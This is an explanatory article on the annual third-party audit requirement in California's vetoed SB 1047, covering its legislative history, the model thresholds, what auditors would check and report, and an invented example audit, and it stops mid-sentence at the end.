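# The annual independent audit requirement in California's SB 1047

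## What was SB 1047, and which developers would it have covered?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that build such models to write safety plans, to test the models before releasing them and, from 1 January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had complied. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California later enacted a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm ZwillGen lists annual third-party audits among the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 leaves out.

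### Purpose and passage

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. According to its findings, future AI without proper human control might help people create new threats to public safety, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and tools for cyberattacks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that June, described the aim as preventing catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Wiener argued to the committee that the state had seen over the previous decade what happens when a new technology grows unchecked. The bill also included protections for whistleblowers, a requirement that operators of large computing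 clusters check who their customers were, and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

The dates and votes come from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's action log for the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May, and the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August. (The next day, the Los Angeles Times gave the Assembly count as 41 to 9 in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), but the log's count is preferable.) The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 on 29 August. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. By then the text had gone through ten amended versions, and the audit rule had changed too.

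The bill had near-unanimous support in May but had lost it by August. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did venture capital firms and several of California's members of Congress, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The companies argued that safety rules were a federal matter and that the bill should have targeted people who misuse AI systems rather than those who build them. Anthropic, another leading developer, became more favorable to the bill after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions, and told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs.

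### Covered models and their developers

The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is the final version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. Its duties would have applied only to developers of a *covered model*, and until 2027 a model could have qualified in two ways.

A model could be covered because of its initial training, in which a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, using a large body of data. The training had to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Anyone could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on additional data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In both cases the developer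 made its own assessment of the cost, which had to be reasonable.

The total number of operations used to train a model is a rough indicator of how capable it is likely to be. The law blog Inside Global Tech noted that SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to test models above that threshold and report to the federal government. According to the blog, the cost test was meant to exclude small companies. The comparable threshold in the European Union's AI Act is ten times lower, at 10^25.

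From 2027, the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), an existing state agency, would have updated the two operation counts every year by regulation. If it failed to act, the original numbers would have stayed in force. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would only have been adjusted for inflation.

The bill covered a model only if its training exceeded both the operations threshold and the $100 million cost threshold, so falling computing prices could leave large models uncovered. The *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the successor bill, cites an estimate by the researchers Heim and Koessler that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At that price, a model just over the operations threshold would not have been covered, and a developer would have needed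 roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The comparison is loose because, according to the post, such estimates are based on the prices of chips, energy and data centres, while the bill used cloud prices. In June 2024, the Assembly committee noted that if training at this scale became cheap and the resulting models proved dangerous, only new legislation could lower the cost threshold.

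The bill defined a *developer* as a person or company that did the initial training of a covered model, or fine-tuned one enough to create a new covered model. The definition also included companies based outside California. A hospital or software firm that only used a covered model was not a developer, and neither was a company that fine-tuned one below the threshold.

The original developer therefore kept duties over copies that other people had altered, and the Assembly committee doubted whether any company could meet them. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). But OpenAI said fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. A company could change a model a great deal while staying far below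 the threshold at which it became responsible for the model. The committee's remedy was the power to update the thresholds, which the enrolled text gave to GovOps.

### Which companies met the thresholds

ABC News reported in August 2024, on the day of the Assembly vote, that no model on the market had reached the $100 million mark. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the bill's computing threshold, which was probably too low for some of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much computing goes into AI models, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10^25 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25, which is half the threshold. The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini are imprecise.

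The bill's likely targets were the few companies already training at close to that scale. Fortune (2024) named Google, Meta and OpenAI as firms with large AI operations that had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, whereas the bill would have imposed legal obligations. A commentary on an early version, *Q and A on proposed SB 1047*, found no openly released model near the threshold except the largest Llama 3, which Meta was then still planning. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* estimated that the top models would pass 10^26 operations in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first model above that threshold as Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released slightly later than projected, in February 2025.

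The number of models that had followed by 2026 is uncertain because many developers do not disclose enough for outsiders to work out how much training compute they used. Epoch AI's table of individual estimates, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has two models above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch marks the Claude Opus 4 estimate as speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may fall below the threshold. The table puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below it, at 6.4 × 10^25, but the *SB 53 FAQs* list OpenAI and xAI as the only two companies publicly known to have passed 10^26. Epoch gives no estimate for several other leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

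The closest thing to a count for 2026 is a projection from Epoch AI, which in May 2025 expected about ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and about thirty by the start of 2027, with anything from ten to eighty plausible at the later date. An unofficial estimate that appears with *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, puts Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model nicknamed Spud at about 10^27 operations, higher than any figure in Epoch AI's table. This estimate is weak evidence because it was inferred from the number of chips each company probably had.

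The $100 million cost test narrows the field further, so the first round of audits would have involved a handful of very rich companies. At Heim and Koessler's mid-2024 price, Grok-3 would have cost over $300 million to train and Claude Opus 4 about $105 million, just above the threshold. On these figures, xAI would almost certainly have needed an auditor in 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI probably would have too. Google and Meta would have joined them whenever they trained a large enough model.

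### What developers had to do

The bill's duties concerned a single kind of danger, which it called *critical harm*. The harm had to be one that a covered model, or a copy or modified version of it, had caused or materially enabled, and it had to fall into one of four classes:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
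- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
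- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a public library. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed.

To manage this risk, the bill required each developer to write a *safety and security protocol*, documented technical and organisational procedures covering the model from training to use by outsiders. The protocol had to set out the developer's protections, a testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, which would have given an outside auditor specific requirements to check.

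Under the bill, a developer had to protect a model against theft and misuse before training it, build in the ability to shut it down, and implement a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Every year it had to send the state a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

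Several of these duties required *reasonable care*, the ordinary legal standard of taking the precautions that the circumstances call for. The enrolled text listed factors that would be relevant but not decisive, including the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. California's attorney general, the state's chief law officer, would enforce the bill and could sue developers in civil court. Developers would send their statements of compliance and incident reports to the same office.

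### Compliance audits and model evaluations

The annual audit was a *compliance audit*, an outside check of whether a company had met stated requirements, in this case the duties just described. People in AI safety also use "auditing" to mean *model evaluation*, which tests what a model can do or tends to do. Under separate provisions of the bill, developers would evaluate their own models before release, and a third party would audit their compliance each year.

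A developer's protocol might require that, before any release, a team of biologists spend two weeks trying to get the model to help them make a dangerous virus, and that a named executive then decide in writing whether to go ahead. The biologists' work is a model evaluation, and its result is a finding about the model, perhaps that it gave no help beyond what textbooks contain. The auditor later examines the company, checking whether the biologists did the work before the release, whether they got the full two weeks, and whether the executive signed.

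A company with a harmless model would fail the audit if it had skipped half its own procedure. Another company might follow its procedure exactly and learn from the biologists that its model is dangerous. In that case the evaluation has worked, and an auditor would next want to know whether the company released the model anyway.

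## How did the audit rule enter the bill, and how did it change?

In early June 2024 the bill made outside audits optional. A stricter version, which was in place only briefly, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model without an auditor's certificate. Eleven weeks after the June version, the bill instead required a yearly audit starting in 2026.

### The optional scheme of early June

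The version of 5 June made senior staff at each developer responsible for conducting audits, "including through third parties as appropriate", so the company could decide whether to use outside auditors. It also required a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to set up an "optional" accreditation process for auditors. Accreditation would have lasted three years, with a possible extension, and an accredited firm could have certified that a developer was following the Division's standards and best practices. Developers would not have had to seek this certification.

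In the March version of the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the Division was part of the state's Department of Technology, and its duties included reviewing the annual reports in which developers certified their compliance. By June it also had to publish anonymised reports of safety incidents, advise the attorney general on possible violations and charge fees to cover its costs.

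### The mandatory certificate

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June and, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan, passed it 8 to 0 with amendments. One amendment, included in the 20 June version of the bill, required outside audits. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available for commercial or public use.

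The committee also changed what an auditor would certify, from compliance with the Division's best practices under the optional scheme to compliance with the developer's legal duties under the bill. For as long as the model stayed in commercial or public use, the developer also had to include a certificate in its yearly submission to the Division, which a senior executive signed under penalty of perjury. The text did not specify what work the auditor had to do or what the certificate had to contain, and it was unclear whether the developer needed a new certificate every year.

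The committee explained several of its other amendments at length, but it gave this one three sentences, which describe the change without arguing for it. The closest it came to giving a reason was at the start of its analysis, where it quoted an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The employees wrote that the companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that internal corporate governance would not be enough to change this. The committee presented the whole bill as a way to strengthen the companies' obligations.

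At the same hearing, the committee also abolished the "limited duty exemption" in the 5 June version. The exemption had let developers avoid most of the bill's requirements by certifying for themselves, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The committee removed it partly because it saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all models of that size as risky. Removing self-certification fit well with requiring outside certification, though the committee did not connect the two.

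The committee said it created the Board of Frontier Models partly because it had given the Division power over both the accreditation of auditors and the computing thresholds. The Division would have decided which companies the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it. To keep that process fair and open, the committee put the Division under a five-member board. The governor would appoint an academic, a member from industry and one from the open-source community, with the Senate's consent, and the leadership of each house would appoint one more member. The committee also moved the Division from the Department of Technology to GovOps.

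The certificate requirement fit poorly with the committee's insistence that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". Releasing a model without a certificate would have been unlawful, and although a private auditor would have issued it, only a state body could have accredited the auditor.

But the penalties were limited. In the June version, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Because a newly trained covered model by definition cost more than $100 million in computing, its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been more than $10 million. A court could have issued an injunction only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent risk to public safety. A rich company could therefore have released a model without a certificate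 and paid the penalty.

The bill set no deadline for the Division to begin accrediting auditors. It included a fallback for the computing thresholds, but none in case the Division had accredited no auditors by 2028. A delay could therefore have made every new release unlawful.

Until the August amendments, a developer also needed the certificate before "using" a model, with no exception for testing. But the developer had to run the model to assess its risks, and the auditor had to certify that the developer had assessed them. The amendments added an exception for training and reasonable evaluation.

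### The yearly report

The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 July and passed it 9 to 1 with further amendments. The 3 July version removed the certificate, which had been in the bill for thirteen days, and the accreditation process. It also dropped the clause that had made senior staff responsible for conducting audits.

A new rule replaced them and became the basis of the final one. Starting on 1 January 2028, every developer would have to hire a third-party auditor each year to check its compliance independently, using "best practices for auditors". The auditor would write a report on the developer's compliance and internal controls, including any violations found. The bill no longer made a model's release depend on the result.

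The Division lost its power to choose auditors but kept a smaller role. It would issue guidance on how to conduct audits and receive each developer's latest audit report as part of a yearly submission, which the developer still had to make under penalty of perjury.

It is unclear why the certificate was dropped, and the bill's text gives no reason. In June, Wiener had agreed to keep working with the privacy committee on several parts of the bill, including enforcement, whistleblower protections and the structure of the Board, but the committee's list of these commitments did not mention auditing. The new rule removed the risk that a shortage of accredited auditors would delay releases, which may have been its purpose. This is an inference from the effect of the change, not from any statement by Wiener or the Judiciary Committee.

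### The August amendments

On 15 August the bill advanced to the Assembly floor with amendments from Wiener. The Tech Policy Press tracker lists the removal of the Frontier Model Division among the main changes. The amendments also replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and narrowed the state's power to act against a developer before any harm has occurred.

The published reasons concern the package of amendments as a whole. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributed the changes to conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community. The Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the aim was to make the bill more palatable to the technology industry. Anthropic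 had proposed abolishing the Division. Before the Assembly vote, Fortune reported Wiener as saying that he did not accept all of the industry's criticisms.

The amended bill divided the Division's work among three bodies. GovOps would write the rules, including binding audit requirements in place of the Division's guidance. The rules would need approval from the Board of Frontier Models, which would now have nine members and no longer supervise a regulator. The attorney general would receive developers' filings.

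The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly submissions, published a summary of its findings and advised the attorney general on possible violations. The enrolled text did not assign these duties to any state body. The attorney general could have read the audit reports and acted on them, but would not have had to. The enrolled text also dropped the Division's power to charge developers fees for its work.

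The start date for audits moved from 2028 to 2026 in the same amendments that abolished the regulator that would have received the audit reports. The 22 August version has the 2026 date and marks changes from the previous version, but it marks none in the audit clause, so the new date must already have been in the 19 August version.

Again, the bill contains no reason for the change. Ending accreditation meant the state no longer needed time to approve auditors, but that probably wasn't the reason, because the 2028 date stayed in the bill for almost seven weeks after accreditation was removed on 3 July. Wiener may have brought the audits forward to compensate for the weaker enforcement powers in the same package, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

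The new date left much less time to prepare. The July version of the bill scheduled the first audits two years after the Board's planned start on 1 January 2026. The August version set both for the same day and gave GovOps until 1 January 2027 to issue its rules. Auditors could have worked for the whole first year without state requirements, relying only on the bill's phrase about best practices.

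The August amendments also changed who would receive the report. The July version required developers to submit it to the Division and had no provision for removing sensitive passages. The later text required them to publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the attorney general, who could ask for the full report. It also guaranteed auditors access to unredacted material and forbade them to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report.

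The 22 August amendments did not change the audit clause, but they renumbered the section on the Board, apparently to make room for new rules on its members' independence. The audit clause in the enrolled text keeps an incorrect cross-reference. It directs auditors to the GovOps regulations under subdivision (d) of the Board section, but subdivision (d) concerns the computing thresholds and the audit regulations are in (e). The lettering may have shifted during the August drafting.

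### The June and final designs compared

| | 20 June version | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 |
| **Timing relative to release** | Certificate required before use or release, and included in the yearly submission | One audit a year, at no fixed point before or after release |
| **Who approves auditors** | The Frontier Model Division, for three years at a time | Nobody, though auditors must follow GovOps rules |
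| **Could an audit block release?** | Yes, because release without a certificate was unlawful | No, though a separate ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk remained |

Suppose a developer finishes testing a new covered model in February 2028 but has skipped one of the tests in its safety and security protocol. Under the June design, an accredited auditor would have had to examine the developer's compliance before release. An auditor who noticed the missing test could have refused the certificate until the developer ran it.

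Under the enrolled text, the developer could have released the model in February without waiting for an auditor. It would still have had to assess the model itself and conclude that no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Within 30 days it would have sent the attorney general a statement of compliance. The auditor might not have arrived until December, after the public had been using the model for ten months.

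That delay is the main thing the bill lost. It matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Under the final rule, an auditor might still have caught a problem before release, since the duties to protect the model and write a protocol began before training, but this would have depended on when in the year the audit fell.

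The final bill also dropped the state's power to decide who could be an auditor. Under the June version, the Division could have rejected firms that lacked the necessary skills. The final bill relied instead on rules for how auditors should work and penalties for those who broke them deliberately or recklessly.

In return, the yearly audit would have started two years sooner and could not have delayed a release. It would also have produced more information than a yes-or-no certificate, because the final rule required a detailed assessment that could record a minor lapse without stopping a product. The audit was also better suited to duties that continue after release, such as reporting safety incidents and reviewing the protocol each year. The June version's yearly submission could have covered these duties too, but only if it required a new certificate each time.

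The change would also have affected auditors' incentives. In both designs the developer chose its auditor. Under June's design, an auditor who refused a certificate would have blocked a product on which the client had spent over $100 million in computing alone, giving the client a strong reason to pressure the auditor or look for a more lenient firm. A violation listed in a yearly report would have done the client less harm, so an auditor might have been more willing to report one, but the developer would also have had less to fear from a bad result.

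## What would the auditor have had to check and report?

The audit rule is in subdivision (e) of section 22603 of the enrolled text, the same section that contains developers' safety duties. It specifies whom a developer must hire, what the auditor may see and what the report must contain, but leaves the audit method to "best practices for auditors" and to rules GovOps would write later.

### Hiring the auditor

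Section 22603(e)(1) required the yearly audit to cover the developer's compliance with "the requirements of this section". The duty to hire an auditor applied to the developer rather than to each model, so a developer with three covered models could apparently have commissioned one audit of all three. The clause didn't set a deadline for the report or say what period the audit had to cover. A developer that hired an auditor in December would arguably have met the yearly requirement even if the report came the following spring.

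The bill did not define best practices for auditors. According to The Recorder's *Navigating California's SB 1047* (2024), a legal commentary published nine days before the veto, the phrase suggested objective criteria and standard methods for auditing AI systems, but the bill named none. The commentary also reported critics' view that best practices in AI safety were still at an early stage. An auditor could have borrowed general practices from financial or security auditing, such as testing a sample of records and keeping evidence for each finding.

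### Access to the developer's material

Section 22603(e)(3) entitled the auditor to unredacted materials "as necessary" for the work. The developer could redact trade secrets and dangerous details from the published copy of its safety and security protocol, so an auditor with only that copy could not have checked those parts.

The clause covered "materials", with no mention of interviews with staff or access to the model itself. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, sort the evidence for such reviews into four tiers:

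- structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes;
- procedural evidence, such as internal reports and descriptions of processes;
- operational evidence, such as staff interviews and watching a process from start to finish;
- technical evidence, such as system logs, evaluation results and the reviewer's own tests.

Structural evidence alone gives little assurance, they argue, because it shows how a company intends to govern itself, not what its staff do. Reviewers learn about undocumented habits mostly from the operational tier. Under SB 1047, an auditor would have had a clear right to the documents in every tier but a weaker claim to interviews and tests. A developer that refused interviews would still have risked leaving the auditor unable to write the detailed assessment the bill required.

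### The four parts of the report

Section 22603(e)(4) required the auditor to produce a report with four parts:

- (A) a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply with the section;
- (B) any instances of noncompliance that the auditor had identified, and any recommendations for improving the developer's policies and processes;
- (C) a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it had put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them the power to ensure it;
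- (D) the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Under part (A), an auditor who found nothing wrong could not have simply written a short letter saying so. Part (B) covered violations however minor, so the auditor would have had to list a report filed an hour late as well as a missing safety test. But the auditor would have had to list only the violations they found, and the bill did not set a minimum for how thoroughly they had to search.

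Part (C) covers internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure that its staff follow its rules. Section 22603(a)(4) already required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance. The auditor would also have assessed the "empowerment" of those staff, which is harder to judge because a company could name a vice-president as responsible for safety and then ignore that person whenever a release date was at stake.

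The four parts would have contained only assessments and a list of violations. The bill didn't require an overall verdict like the opinion a financial auditor normally gives on a company's accounts as a whole, so readers would have had to decide for themselves how serious the violations were.

### What fell outside the audit

The words "this section" limited the audit to section 22603. The required audit therefore did not cover the rules for operators of large computing clusters in section 22604 or the whistleblower protections in section 22607. For example, the auditor would not have had to check whether a developer had illegally punished an employee for going to the attorney general. Section 22607 also banned certain false or misleading statements about the developer's safety and security protocol. An auditor might have noticed such a statement while comparing the protocol with the company's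 practice, but would not have had to look for one.

One part of section 22607 required developers to set up a channel for employees to report violations anonymously, and to share the reports with company officers at least once a quarter. The auditor could probably have examined this requirement indirectly under part (C), because such a channel is an internal control in the ordinary sense.

The audit would have covered every requirement in section 22603, from cybersecurity before training to the yearly review of safeguards. The audit rule was itself one of those requirements, so an auditor in 2027 could have checked whether the developer had hired an auditor in 2026. The section did not apply where it strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the auditor would have had to leave out any work exempted by such a conflict.

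### Three ways of checking the duties

The duties in section 22603 differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them. The bill did not classify them, but roughly, an auditor could check some from records, others need a technical review, and others depend on a legal or scientific judgment.

| Method | Duty | Clause of section 22603 |
|---|---|---|
| **Records** | Keep a written protocol, with the dates of all revisions | (a)(3), (a)(5) |
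| | Designate senior staff responsible for compliance | (a)(4) |
| | Review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general | (a)(6), (a)(7) |
| | Reevaluate procedures and safeguards every year | (d) |
| | Submit a signed statement of compliance every year, and within 30 days of first release | (f), (h) |
| | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | (g) |
| **Technical review** | Be able to shut down training and all copies under the developer's control | (a)(2) |
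| | Implement the protocol as written | (a)(4) |
| | Record tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them | (b)(2) |
| **Judgment** | Protect the model against theft and misuse in ways appropriate to the risk | (a)(1) |
| | Write a protocol that would, if followed, satisfy the duty of reasonable care | (a)(3)(A) |
| | Take reasonable care in designing tests and safeguards, and in making harm traceable to the model | (a)(3)(C), (a)(8), (b)(3), (b)(4) |
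| | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | (c) |

An auditor could check most of the duties in the top group by looking at the company's files and the relevant dates. For example, the auditor would check that the protocol was on the company's website and that the statement of compliance was signed and dated. Incident reports would be harder to check because an unreported incident leaves no report to inspect. The auditor would have to search security logs for events that the company might have had to report, then decide whether each one "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", as the bill's definition required.

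A technical review requires someone who understands how companies test AI models. To replicate a test, an outsider needs to know which version of the model the developer used, what instructions and tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how the developer scored the answers. A lawyer or accountant could confirm that a file of test results exists but probably not that it is complete. The shutdown requirement also needs a practical check, perhaps a drill that the auditor watches, because a written shutdown plan may omit copies of the model running on another team's machines.

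An auditor would have needed more than one method to check some duties. For example, Section 22603(b)(1) required a developer to assess, before release, whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The auditor could have used records to confirm that the assessment took place and a technical review to learn how the developer did it, but would have needed scientific judgment to decide whether its conclusion was right.

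### Why reasonable care is hard to audit

Courts usually apply the standard of reasonable care after someone has been hurt, when they know what went wrong and can ask whether a careful company would have prevented it. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to apply it to a developer's precautions against disasters that might never happen.

An auditor could have assessed some of the bill's four factors for judging reasonable care more easily than others. It would have been well placed to check how faithfully a developer followed its protocol and how thoroughly it documented risks. Judging the protocol's quality takes specialists in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Comparing it with other companies' protocols would have been difficult, because an auditor would normally have seen those only in redacted form. The factors were also "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could have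 found a developer careless even if an auditor had judged it favourably on all four.

The ban on risky releases in section 22603(c) would have been even harder to audit. It applied "if there is an unreasonable risk", so under a literal reading, a company could have broken the rule by releasing a dangerous model that it had tested thoroughly and honestly concluded was safe. To check compliance, an auditor would have had to estimate how dangerous the model was, mostly from tests that the developer had designed and run.

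Homewood and colleagues write that reviewers facing open-ended commitments of this kind may spend a long time working out what a commitment means, or may report that they cannot determine whether the company has met it. A commitment may also be so vague that almost any conduct satisfies it, which reduces the review to ticking boxes. Their paper concerns companies' voluntary safety frameworks, but reviewers would face a similar difficulty under a statute that used equally open terms.

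Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need meaningful safety standards to audit a company against. The first SB 1047 audits might have taken place before GovOps had issued any.

But the same paper gives a reason to audit reasonable care anyway. Courts may later find companies that use AI systems negligent for their decisions, and an audit can document in advance that a company followed recognised practices. Brundage and colleagues also expect that developers could use audits as evidence in court. On this view, an SB 1047 audit would have been useful even if it didn't settle whether a developer had taken reasonable care, because it would have given whoever decided the question later a dated, independent account of what the developer knew and did.

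### How much the objective protocol would have helped

Section 22603(a)(3)(B) of the bill partly addressed this problem by requiring an objective and specific protocol. The developer would have had to turn a general duty into specific instructions before the audit.

Homewood and colleagues recommend a similar approach, called a control framework. A company sets an objective, such as keeping its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) accurate after a model's release. It then lists concrete measures, or controls, that support the objective. In their example, two named staff members monitor the safety case, the company reviews possible threats every quarter, and the team meets after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and records whether the company has implemented each one.

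An auditor would have had little trouble checking a protocol in this form, and could have reported a vague protocol as itself a violation. The requirement would therefore have discouraged companies from protecting themselves with loose wording. It might also have encouraged them to promise less, since an auditor could have found them in breach of any precise promise.

The developer would still have chosen the content of the protocol. A rule that staff must test a model for four hours before release is objective and easy to check, but it would be a poor safeguard against biological weapons. Section 22603(a)(3)(A) dealt with this by requiring protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if the developer implemented them successfully. The auditor would have had to apply that open-ended standard to decide whether four hours was enough, so the objective wording only made it easier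 to check whether a developer had followed its protocol.

Leading developers may also dislike writing such detailed requirements. Anthropic's earlier safety policies linked levels of AI capability to lists of required controls. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks instead for a strong argument that the risks are low. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. That flexibility may suit a fast-changing technology, but a third party could not "readily ascertain" whether a company had met a requirement to make a strong argument.

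### An invented example

In this invented example, a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million and releases it on 16 March 2026. The model exceeds both thresholds, so the company must hire an auditor that year, and it does so in September. GovOps has not yet issued its rules, so the auditor works from the bill and general auditing practice.

The auditor checks the records first. The company wrote its protocol before training began and published a redacted copy on its website, and the attorney general has received a redacted copy. The chief technology officer signed the statement of compliance, and the company sent it on 10 April, 25 days after the release, within the 30-day limit.

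According to the security log, an engineer noticed at 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 June that a contractor had copied some of the model's weights to an unapproved server. The company reported this to the attorney general at 3 p.m. the following Monday, 102 hours later. Its lawyers argue that the report took only 71 hours, because nobody had confirmed that the files were weights until 4 p.m. on Friday. Under section 22603(g), however, the 72-hour limit could also run from when the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and the engineer's message on Thursday identified the files by name. The auditor concludes that the report was late and notes the company's disagreement.

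For the technical review, the auditor brings in a specialist in testing AI models. The protocol requires six tests of dangerous capabilities before release, and the specialist examines the records of three. Two are complete. The third test measured whether the model could help attack a power grid. Its record contains a score and a general description but does not identify the version of the model or the tools it could use, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

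The auditor then turns to the release decision. The protocol allows release if people without biology training score at most 10 percentage points higher with the model than with only the internet on a written test about making a dangerous virus. The company measured a difference of 6 points. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and followed its rule, but will find it much harder to judge whether 10 points was a sensible limit or whether a written test predicts what people could do in a laboratory. The auditor consults a biologist, who calls the limit defensible, but one competitor has published a stricter one. The auditor reports this evidence without concluding whether the remaining risk is unreasonable.

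One finding in the report might read as follows:

> Section 22603(b)(2) requires test records that allow third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The company did not comply, because its record of the power-grid test does not identify the model version or the tools available to the model. The executive responsible for compliance had no access to the testing team's files and approved the release based on a summary. We recommend that the company adopt a standard form for test records and give this executive the power to delay a release until the records are complete.

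The opening sentences report an instance of noncompliance, as part (B) required. The sentence about the executive belongs under part (C), because it traces the gap to a weakness in the company's internal controls.

On the web page where it records changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four comparable lapses that an internal review found in 2024. The company had completed one round of evaluations three days late, which an auditor could have found from records. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and an auditor would probably have needed a technical review to notice this. Another lapse arose because it was unclear whether the company had to update its policy when it changed a set of test tasks.

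The remaining shortfall shows that a company can commit to more than the science allows. Anthropic's policy mentioned a safety buffer that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish, and the company explained that existing techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk, and an outside auditor would have had to decide whether to accept that judgment.

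### No new tests and no approval of releases

In the example, the auditor never uses the model, because section 22603(e) required a compliance audit, not a new model evaluation. An auditor could have repeated one of the company's tests to check its records, if the company allowed it.

The auditor also would not have approved the release, which in the example came six months before the audit began. The finding about the power-grid test would not alone have required the company to withdraw the model. If the auditor had found evidence of an unreasonable risk, the ban in section 22603(c) would have applied to the model's continued use, as it would have without an audit.

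### What research says about such audits

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which examines whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and how the company implements it are good enough to manage the risks. SB 1047 combined the two, because an adequate protocol was one of the legal requirements that the auditor had to check. The auditor would have examined both whether the invented company ran its virus test and whether the 10-point limit was careful enough.

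Anthropic's current policy separates these tasks. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separate outside reviewers may examine the reasoning in its risk reports and say whether they disagree with the main claims. The policy requires this second kind of review only in limited cases, such as when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. The narrower procedural review is easier to do reliably, but a company with a weak policy could pass it.

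How much confidence an audit can give also depends on how deeply the auditor looks. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in the auditor's time, access and methods:

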